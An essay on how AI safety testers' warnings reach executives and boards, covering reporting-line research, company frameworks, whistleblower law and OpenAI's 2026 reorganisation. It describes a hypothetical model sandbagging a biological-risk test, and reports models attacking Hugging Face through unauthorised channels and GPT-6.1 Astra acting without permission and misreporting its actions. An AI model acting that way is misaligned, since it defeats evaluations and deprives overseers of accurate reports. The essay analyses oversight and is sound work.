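American banks whose risk officers reported directly to the board did better in the financial crisis, but an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors suggests that reporting to the board has a drawback. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) compared how the auditors assessed fraud risk when they reported to management and when they reported to the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts and auditors.

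The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the committee rather than to management, so they assessed the risk as lower. Regulators had promoted reporting directly to the committee to make auditors more independent.

One possible reason is that the committee had become another boss. After several large American companies collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules gave audit committees much more authority over internal audit. A summary published by the IIA, the auditors' professional body, *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk*, suggests that this power may have created new threats to objectivity. A false alarm may also be more embarrassing in front of directors. An auditor can raise a tentative suspicion with a manager and withdraw it the next day, but a committee may not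 meet again for months. And the managers she works with every day may resent hearing about the problem from the board.

The experiment is consistent with the bank results. A risk officer who reports to the board may keep her job after an unwelcome warning and still soften the next one. An AI developer could reduce this effect by asking testers to record their risk ratings before anyone decides who will read them, then sending the same document to managers and directors. If the board received only a separate summary, a tester might change "high risk" to "moderate risk" while writing it, perhaps without noticing.

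### How to read the number of reports

A company that wants to know whether its staff speak up will probably start by counting their reports, but the count depends on both how many problems there are and what share of them staff report. In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 problems in its first year and staff report 30% of them, which gives 30 reports. The next year it has 40 problems and staff report 90% of them, which gives 36. The number of problems has fallen by 60%, and the number unreported has fallen from 70 to 4, but a director who sees only the report totals would conclude that safety had become 20% worse.

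In a study of medication errors in eight hospital nursing units, published in 1996, Edmondson expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but the data showed more. She began to suspect that these teams were more willing to discuss their mistakes, so more of them came to light. A second researcher, who did not know the error figures, observed the units and ranked them by openness, and the ranking closely matched the rates of detected errors. The study covered only eight units and had no count of the errors that stayed hidden, so it can't show which unit was safest, but it does show why a manager shouldn't assume that the unit with the fewest recorded errors is the safest.

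An absence of reports is just as hard to interpret. In a recent national survey in Saudi Arabia, 48.3% of healthcare practitioners had reported no safety events, according to *Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital*. Some may have seen nothing go wrong, and others may have seen something and kept quiet.

An independent check can help to separate the reporting rate from the number of problems. Suppose auditors examine a random sample of the company's projects in its first year and find 20 problems, 6 of which staff had already reported. That suggests a reporting rate of 30%, and dividing the 30 reports by 0.3 gives an estimate of 100 problems in total. If the auditors find 10 problems the following year, 9 of which staff had already reported, the rate is 90% and the estimate is 40.

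This works only if the auditors are as likely to find a reported problem as an unreported one of the same kind. Different methods often find different kinds of problem. Singer and Tucker cite a hospital that compared five sources of safety information, including incident reports, patient complaints and executive visits, and found little overlap between them. If an AI developer's auditors read test logs while its staff mostly report pressure from managers, the overlap will be small even when staff report everything they see, and the estimate would greatly exaggerate how much they hide.

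The effect of raising a concern also depends on who hears it. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, based on interviews with managers and professionals, that speaking to peers and speaking to superiors have different effects. A safety team could post fifty worried messages in its chat channel, and the chief executive would not learn of them unless someone passed them on.

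An executive who sets a target for more reports could make matters worse. Tucker and Singer argue that organisations may do better to fix the problems they already know about than to collect more reports, because fixing problems builds their ability to fix others. A board that asks for the number of reports could also ask how many led to a decision, how long the decision took, and how many of the people who reported a problem heard back.

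### Which findings fit AI safety staff

The finding most likely to carry over from hospitals to AI companies is that asking for concerns and then ignoring them does harm, because it doesn't depend much on what people earn or make. The hospitals' success with easy problems should be applied more carefully. An executive who buys faster test servers within a week shows the safety team that he acts on what he hears, which may encourage someone to raise a harder problem later. But he could also fix dozens of small problems and never deal with a model that helps people build weapons. Tucker and Singer think organisations need to solve both easy and hard problems.

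Because of how they are paid, AI safety researchers may fear speaking up for different reasons than nurses do. Those at leading developers can often find another well-paid job quickly, so the threat of dismissal should worry them less than it would worry many nurses. But they may also hold shares that they lose if they leave too soon. Suppose a researcher has $3 million in such shares and sees a 2% chance that speaking up will cost her the job. Her expected loss is $60,000. For a nurse who faces the same chance and would lose $20,000 in wages before finding a new job, the expected loss is $400. The researcher can better afford her loss, though, and legal protection might reduce the risk for either of them.

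Owning company shares can also discourage staff from raising concerns, even when nobody would punish them for it, because delaying a model may lower the shares' value. But an accident could cost shareholders far more than a delay, so an employee who thinks an accident is likely has a financial reason to speak up.

AI safety staff also work on risks that experts dispute. A nurse can point to the leaking roof, but a tester who thinks a model is hiding some of its abilities may have only a few odd results and an argument. She has to worry about looking alarmist as well as disloyal, and if the executive disagrees, she may not be able to tell whether he weighed her argument or ignored it. She is more like the auditors, who had to judge the risk of a fraud that might not exist, so their tendency to soften warnings for powerful readers probably applies fairly well to her. Feedback would also have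 to change, because the executive often can't report that he has fixed the problem. He can instead explain why he disagrees and what test result would change his mind.

The people Detert and Treviño interviewed may be the closest match to AI safety staff, since half of the units did research and development at a technology company, though AI researchers may be more used to arguing with their bosses. There is little direct evidence. A former OpenAI researcher claimed that colleagues became afraid to talk to outsiders after the dismissals of autumn 2026, but that claim concerns outside evaluators rather than executives. A developer that plans to move its safety team could learn more by surveying the staff anonymously before and after the move. The survey could ask whether they had kept a concern to themselves in the past month and, if so, whether they did it because they feared the consequences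 or because they expected no result.

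## How a safety concern travels to the chief executive and the board

When a tester raises a safety concern, it has to get past other people before it reaches someone who can delay a launch. If she knows the chief executive, she may be able to skip most of them. Developers' published rules and some recent laws set out reporting routes that should also work for a tester who has never met the chief executive.

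In an invented example, a developer uses 100 automated tasks to test whether a model could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous biological threat. It decides beforehand that a score of 60 would suggest the model could. A new model solves 52, but a tester suspects from its written reasoning that it recognises the tasks as a test. Three weeks before the model's launch, she rewrites 20 of the tasks to look like routine laboratory work, and it solves 15 of them, up from 10 in their original form. The model may have been hiding some of its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or she may simply have written clearer questions.

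### From the tester to OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's rules would require staff to report the score of 52. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run a set of automated tests on every covered model before deployment and put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The report should also contain any noteworthy observations that affect how to read the results. The 20 rewritten tasks belong among these observations, but the people compiling the report will include them only if they consider the tasks noteworthy.

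The tester can cite OpenAI's own framework to persuade them. It lists sandbagging among the dangers the company is investigating, and under it, staff who find sandbagging should either test the model in a way that overcomes it or work from a cautiously high estimate of what the model can do. If the framework didn't mention sandbagging, she would have to convince her manager that the problem exists before arguing about her 20 tasks.

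The advisory group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence, such as tests by outside experts. OpenAI classes this level of biological ability as "Critical", and if a model reached it, the company would have to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. At the lower "High" level, it could continue development under tighter security while it built the safeguards it needed for release.

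The group also judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, and tries to make recommendations that are as targeted as possible and cause as little disruption as possible. It can't stop a launch itself, because the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. Under an appendix to the framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

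| Step at OpenAI | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into the Capabilities Report | Staff who compile it | Safety Advisory Group, by asking for more evidence | Safety Advisory Group |
| Whether the model has crossed a threshold and the safeguards are sufficient | Safety Advisory Group, as a recommendation | Company leadership | Company leadership |
| Whether to release the model | Chief executive or someone he designates | Board | The public, in a summary that can leave out sensitive details |

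The tester can also check whether her finding got through. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. If the summary doesn't mention the rewritten tasks, she knows someone left them out or thought them unimportant. But OpenAI can limit these summaries when the information is highly sensitive, and biological results are likely to qualify.

Any employee can report a possible violation of the framework, and OpenAI commits to investigating such reports. This would help the tester if her manager had deleted the 20 tasks from the report to protect the launch date. It would help her less if the advisory group had read about the tasks and decided that 20 were too few to prove anything, because she would then be disagreeing with a decision that followed the rules.

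Formal decisions can move quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. But executives already had strong reason to watch the cyber tests, because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face less than a month earlier. The case is therefore weak evidence about how a concern would reach executives if it came from a lone tester with an ambiguous result.

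OpenAI was behind schedule in updating its framework. In 2025 it had expected to do so before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August, 11 days after the announcement about Astra, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a newer process that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Earlier reviews would help the tester because she could raise her result before anyone had set a launch date. But the post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, and does not specify who chooses which determinations the group sees.

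### The board's Safety and Security Committee

If the chief executive rejects a warning, the board can still act on it. Altman was a member of the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024, so anyone who appealed to it against his decision would have been appealing partly to him. Later that year OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee without him. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members at the time were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

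The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), an agreement with California's attorney general lets Kolter attend all meetings of the company's own board and see what it receives about AI safety decisions. O'Brien reported that the committee has the authority to halt releases. Kolter said, a little more modestly, that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. An outsider therefore can't tell whether executives launch models on time because the committee found nothing wrong or because it rarely objects.

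In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government on testing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he votes on its own board and is only an observer on the company's. The announcement also states that he will keep out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government post.

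Christiano is well qualified to judge a result like the tester's, and he already takes such dangers seriously. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the next year and a 15% risk in the next three. He wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

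But he can judge only the results he hears about. If the committee learns about a model from the executives who want to launch it, he may never be told about the 20 rewritten tasks. If the committee had its own staff, they could talk to testers and read the original reports. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

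### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold and whether to release it. If they decide to release it, they must first report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of Anthropic's directors. They must send their decision, the capability report, and the feedback that staff and outside experts gave on the report.

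A tester who put her objection in that feedback could expect the directors to receive it even if the two executives disagreed with her. Under the policy, the executives must inform the board but don't need its approval, though a board can always give its chief executive instructions.

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must update the board regularly on serious cases. Complaints about the officer's own conduct can go to a director instead. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the role. His appointment puts someone who understands the models very close to the final decision, but a tester with a complaint about a rushed test might take it to a leader of the research that produced the model.

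Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan, which corporate committees review and approve. The framework gives the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council as examples, but doesn't specify which committee would handle a particular case. A tester could be fairly sure that a committee would see the plan, but if her manager left the rewritten tasks out of it, she would find it harder to work out whom to persuade.

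### The odds that a concern arrives

Reports on planned tests reach decision-makers because the rules require it, but an informal warning reaches them only if people choose to pass it on. If the published accounts of OpenAI's structure are correct, a tester's warning might have to pass through her manager, the head of safety, the vice-president of research and safety and the chief research officer before it reached Altman. If each of these four people independently had a 0.8 probability of passing it on, it would reach him with a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. With two people in the chain, the probability would be 0.64.

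A second channel can make up for a long chain. If the tester can also write to a hotline that gets concerns to the chief executive half the time, her warning is lost only when both routes fail. The probability of that is 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.30, so her warning arrives about 70% of the time. Without the hotline, each of the four managers would have to pass on about 91% of concerns instead of 80% to match that rate. The hotline may well be easier, since raising the managers' rate could mean changing the habits of four busy people.

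These figures are invented, and the calculation for the hotline assumes that its failures are independent of the managers' failures. That assumption is wrong if the same fear affects both routes. Suppose half of all concerns are harmless to raise and the other half would embarrass the same powerful executive. The harmless ones get through the managers 72% of the time and through the hotline 90% of the time, while the embarrassing ones get through each route only 10% of the time. On average, the managers still deliver 41% of concerns and the hotline 50%. But the two routes together now deliver only 58%, because most of the concerns the hotline delivers would have got through the managers anyway. Together they deliver only 19% of the embarrassing concerns.

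A shared manager causes a similar problem. If the chief research officer is the last person in the chain and also reads the hotline's messages before they go to Altman, both routes depend on him. He passes on 80% of what he sees, so adding channels through his office can't get more than 80% of concerns to the chief executive, but adding one that bypasses him can. This is also a reason for directors to hear from some staff directly instead of relying on a summary the chief executive has approved.

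(Within a single chain, shared attitudes can actually help. If all four managers would pass a concern on in 80% of cases and none of them would in the other 20%, each still has a probability of 0.8, but the concern arrives 80% of the time rather than 41%. The danger is that the 20% it loses may be the ones that matter most.)

A company could measure some of these probabilities by sending practice warnings through its own channels and counting how many arrived, how late, and in what form. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department also runs exercises in which staff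 practise delivering such messages in under ten minutes. Practice warnings at a company would help to find delays caused by a full inbox or a manager on holiday, but they would reveal much less about whether fear stops people from passing on real concerns, because forwarding a practice message carries no career risk.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This should include someone who tests models for biological risks, but it might not include an engineer who trains models and is the first to notice a dangerous shortcut.

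The developer may not punish or silence covered employees for reporting a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. This protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

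Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees a way to report these dangers anonymously inside the company. Every month, they must update the person who made the report on the investigation and on what they have done in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report.

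The quarterly rule comes closest to replacing personal ties with a required reporting route. A tester who isn't close to any executive can still count on the directors receiving her report, whether or not her managers find it convincing. The monthly updates should also help, because staff are less likely to speak up when they expect no response.

The rule is much less useful for stopping a particular launch. If the company shares reports every 91 days and the tester files hers on a random day, the chance that the directors see it within three weeks is 21 in 91, or 23%. Anonymity may not protect her much either. Everyone on her team knows who rewrote the 20 tasks, and she can't leave the rewritten tasks out of her report without losing her best evidence.

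It is also not obvious that five extra solved tasks amount to a specific and substantial danger. A federal law that protects government contractors uses similar wording, and Hastings-Woodhouse sees the same problem there because experts dispute these risks. Hastings-Woodhouse also mentions a proposal to protect people who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. The tester could meet that standard much more easily, but so could employees with weaker evidence.

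The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. Under the Code, companies should divide responsibility for these risks among four roles. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees risk. Executives who run research and product are responsible for the risks their own work creates. At least one other executive, who may not also run research or product, supports and monitors them. Somebody else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the arrangement works.

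The third of these roles gives a tester a senior manager whose job does not depend on launching the model. At OpenAI, either of the two managers between the head of safety and Altman would have to give up their research duties to take this role, though the company may have given it to someone else.

The Code's measure on risk culture is looser. It describes signs of a healthy culture, such as leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, anonymous surveys in which employees feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that staff use and managers act on. Companies should also tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against those who give information to the authorities. Most of these provisions don't require anyone to pass a particular warning to a particular person, but the survey would at least show the board whether employees trust the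 channels they have.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules. The framework's risk-assessment process applies to covered models that the company has released, and only in some cases to models it uses internally. A tester whose model is three weeks from launch would therefore depend mainly on the older Preparedness Framework, which the company describes as the foundation of its approach.

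### How outside reviewers score the companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, assesses the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The median for governance, which includes decision-making, audits, board oversight and risk culture, was 20%.

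The scores for independent oversight were especially low. The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic got 75% because it describes a similar post in detail, and three other companies got 25% for mentioning a related one. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most frameworks also didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto, so a tester who read one might not know which executive to approach. Companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development.

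The companies could improve these scores quickly by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company achieved on each governance criterion and found that a company matching all of them would score 75%. The equivalent figure for analysing and evaluating risk was 39%. They suggest that governance is easier because companies can borrow from older industries, whereas some methods of measuring AI risk do not exist yet.

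They also acknowledge that a company's documents may not reflect its practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. This is a particular problem for their criterion on speaking up. A written promise that staff may raise concerns without retaliation counts as a commitment even if nobody at the company believes it. A small company where testers argue with the chief executive every day could score badly because it has never written down a procedure.

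Documents still have some legal weight, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is harder to violate, so the fines may encourage companies to keep their promises vague. The low scores could instead embarrass companies into being specific.

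The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on a wider range of safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The index also covers whistleblowing, and in July 2025 OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy, so outsiders could check its terms.

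The panel relies on public information and companies' answers to a survey, so it too grades what companies disclose more than how they respond when a tester reports a problem. Neither assessment traced how a real warning moved through a company. An internal auditor or an embedded evaluator could trace a sample of past warnings.

### Channels that have to settle a dispute

None of these routes helps the tester much if everyone has read about her 20 tasks and the advisory group still thinks they prove little. Directors who receive an anonymous report learn that somebody disagrees, but they can note this and move on. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent expert organisation. That would let more people see her warning, but none of them would have to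 decide who was right.

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels for telling leaders about a disagreement from channels for trying to resolve it, and recommends the second kind for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that equals or surpasses humans in all cognitive areas. Hastings-Woodhouse bases this recommendation on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for staff with differing professional opinions. A three-person panel reviews each case, ideally made up of people who have relevant technical knowledge and work outside the dissenter's chain of command. A surrogate can present the case to keep the dissenter anonymous, and the dissenter can appeal the panel's decision. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that internal auditors could sit on such panels in an AI project.

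A panel could settle the tester's dispute with fairly little work. It might ask a colleague who doesn't know her results to rewrite another 40 randomly chosen tasks to look like routine work. It might also have both sides agree beforehand how large an improvement would show that the model had been holding back. To check her other explanation, the colleague could also write clearer versions that still look like a test. If only the versions disguised as routine work raised the score, the advisory group would have a much stronger reason to treat the threshold as crossed. If both versions raised it, she could accept that clearer wording explained the result.

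Disputes about how much risk to accept are harder to resolve, because no experiment can settle them. The panel could still require the chief executive to answer the dissenter's argument in writing. He might reject the argument, but his answer would show that he knew about it.

The company would also have to decide whether to delay the launch until the panel answers. If it doesn't, the answer may come too late to matter, but waiting would let any employee delay a product by filing a dissent. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes graded pauses for a similar problem during training. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, as Toyota workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord. Keeping it stopped would require a written justification, perhaps within the hour, and approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision.

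An employee could abuse this power to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version, in which staff can only request a pause and a risk team must review the request quickly. This would make sabotage harder, but it would also delay a pause in an emergency.

A company would have to worry about domestic competitors during a pause, unlike a single government project. If a one-day pause costs $5 million and one pause in 50 prevents an accident, the pauses prevent at least as much loss as they cost when the average accident would have cost $250 million or more. However, much of that loss might fall on outsiders rather than the company.

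Even a good dissent channel helps only if people dare to use it. Most agencies with such channels formally prohibit retaliation, but Hastings-Woodhouse reports that it has occasionally happened and that fear of it has often deterred people. The surrogate would only partly protect the tester, since her colleagues already know about the rewritten tasks. She would be better protected if the panel could also check her next pay review. The panel would also need a deadline, because if it takes two months, it can't settle a dispute about a launch that is three weeks away.

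## What happened when OpenAI moved safety staff into research

OpenAI moved safety staff into its research organisation in May 2024 and again in July 2026. Both moves put them closer to the people who train its models and under the same managers. The 2026 move is more useful to study because it included the staff who test models before release, and OpenAI has since had to decide whether to release models that worried its testers. But the attack on Hugging Face began the day after the move became public, so almost everything OpenAI has done about safety since then could be a response to the attack rather than an effect of the move.

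### The teams OpenAI closed between 2024 and 2026

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to research how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and pledged 20% of its computing power to the work. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its researchers into the wider research organisation. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him.

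Leike's complaint suggests that having a separate team is not enough. OpenAI had publicly promised the Superalignment team resources, and one of the company's co-founders helped lead it, but Leike still thought OpenAI neglected the team's work.

The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wrote that he could research and publish more freely outside the industry, and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. The newsletter Obsolete described his resignation as part of a move away from the company's original mission, which is a stronger claim than Brundage made.

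In February 2026, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* that OpenAI had closed a third team, Mission Alignment, and given its seven members other jobs. Altman had set up the team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. According to Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026), OpenAI had also described the team's purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist.

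These closures suggest that OpenAI doesn't keep separate safety teams for long. They are poor evidence about what happens when testers work for researchers, because closing AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment didn't put the people who test models under research managers. Mission Alignment had seven people and a broad remit, so it could hardly have replaced Superalignment, a large technical research programme. The Next Web nonetheless calls it Superalignment's successor, and news reports often list the closures as a single pattern.

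### The case for the July 2026 merger, and the case against

The July change did affect the testers. Johannes Heidecke's safety systems group had handled alignment work and tests for dangerous capabilities. When he left, Mark Chen put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese and made Saachi Jain their interim head. Wired broke the story on 10 July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models at a "much faster cadence" and therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

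To illustrate his point about speed, suppose a safety team needs two weeks to test each finished model. If the company releases a model every 26 weeks, the tests take up about 8% of that time. If it releases one every six weeks, they take up a third, and executives will be much keener to cut them short. A team that starts testing during training can do most of its work before anyone is waiting for the model.

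Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than a separate one. Jain's staff assess models that Chen's researchers build, and Chen appears to be two levels above her. *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, in Tom's Guide, acknowledges that safety staff who work alongside researchers may spot problems sooner, but asks who will push back when the safest choice conflicts with a product launch.

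Both arguments can be right because Chen's is about how closely safety staff work with researchers and the critics' is about whom safety staff report to. OpenAI could have used dual reporting to give safety staff both an earlier role and some independence. Chen's remark about coordination may be his answer to this, since a manager in charge of both groups can settle their disputes quickly. This helps the safety team only if the manager sometimes decides in its favour.

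Glaese was already head of alignment as well as a vice-president of research, so OpenAI did not put its safety staff under someone whose only job was to make models more capable. That makes the merger less one-sided than some critics imply.

### What the defenders of integration argued in 2024

When OpenAI made the move in 2024, several outside AI safety experts defended it. They told The Information that walling off Superalignment from other researchers may have been a mistake, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". The Information also wrote that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure, which seemed to put more power directly under Altman.

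The newsletter Hyperdimensional went further, arguing that a developer should build safety into every part of its work. It cited the Challenger and Columbia disasters as cases in which managers had ignored safety teams' warnings. The inquiries found a somewhat different problem. NASA's safety staff were absent from the Challenger launch decision and too dependent on the shuttle programme in the Columbia case, so the disasters support critics of integration at least as much as its advocates.

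One reader objected that Superalignment was a research project rather than a watchdog, and that a company could integrate safety work everywhere and still keep such a team. This distinction matters for the 2026 merger because sharing a manager with the people who train current models may do little harm to researchers who are inventing ways to control future ones. It is riskier for testers, whose findings can delay that manager's own work.

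The author also discounted Leike's criticism as coming from someone who had lost a power struggle. He said he would pay more attention to concrete events, such as a single case of a model behaving as the pessimists feared. The attack on Hugging Face was arguably such a case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models communicated through unauthorised channels. The attack weakens his argument that there was little evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that a separate safety team would have prevented it.

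### Why the Hugging Face attack says little about the merger

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Even if OpenAI had changed its reporting lines a week or two before Wired found out, it must have built most of the test environment and chosen most of the safeguards under the old structure, so critics can't fairly blame the merger for those choices. To use the attack as proof that the old structure failed, supporters of the merger would need to know who approved the tests and whether anyone had warned about the weak points.

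The disruption itself may have done some harm. According to Axios, Wired later described the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models as being in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the company discovered the attack. People who are unsure who their manager is may be slower to pass on a warning. But any reorganisation carries that risk, including one that moves safety staff out of research.

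Sources disagree about whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, argued that nobody now had a view of all the catastrophic risks together. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for an earlier version of the article and said it understood that only the team's leader had changed. Both sides agree that different people are responsible for biological and cyber risks. If they all report to Jain, as OpenAI says, it is her job to notice a danger that spans several areas, such as a model that is only moderately good at hacking but can work alone for days.

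### The August pause and the shelved model

In August, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

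Jain told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. In tests, it sometimes continued a project without asking permission and sometimes misreported its own actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to cut corners on hard tasks. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits.

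This is good evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that a safety team inside research cannot stop a release. Jain worked under Glaese in the merged structure, her team's tests found a problem, and OpenAI gave up a major launch, citing that problem. One case can refute that claim, but not the milder claim that such a team stops fewer releases than a separate team would, because nobody knows what a separate team would have done with the same results. It is also unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it to the press, but Altman may have made it for other reasons.

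The shelving doesn't entirely support Chen either, because involving safety staff early should help a company avoid cancelling a model a few weeks before its launch. Perhaps training was too far along by July for the merger to make a difference, or safety staff raised the problem early and researchers could not fix it, or safety staff joined no earlier than they had before the merger.

### Outside pressure as a rival explanation

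OpenAI was in serious trouble that week, so executives might have decided it was a bad month to release a model that misreports its actions even if they had no interest in Jain's views. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) recounts that the company apologised on the Monday for a June intrusion into Australian government websites. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. The company was also reportedly looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Forty-two state attorneys general had been investigating it since the summer, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

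In an invented calculation, an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the merged team can stop a release. If it can, the observer expects OpenAI to shelve a model with these test results 90% of the time. If it can't, the observer still expects executives to shelve the model for their own reasons 60% of the time in such a bad week, but only 10% of the time in a quiet month. If OpenAI shelves the model, the observer's confidence that the team can stop a release should rise to only 60% in the bad week, but to 90% in the quiet month.

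Public pressure doesn't fully explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The attack on Hugging Face was already notorious when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. Public anger can make executives more cautious, but somebody has to tell them which model is the problem. Executives may also have listened to the safety team because they were under pressure, in which case the team might lose its influence when the pressure fades.

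In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. On this view, even a well-placed safety team is weak protection because it depends on executives who could still decide the other way.

### Why safety leaders left

Departures are easy to overinterpret because they are public and simple to count. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band whose drummers keep dying, but conceded that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to speed up its products. The table lists only the reasons people gave for their own departures.

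| Person | Post | Left | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
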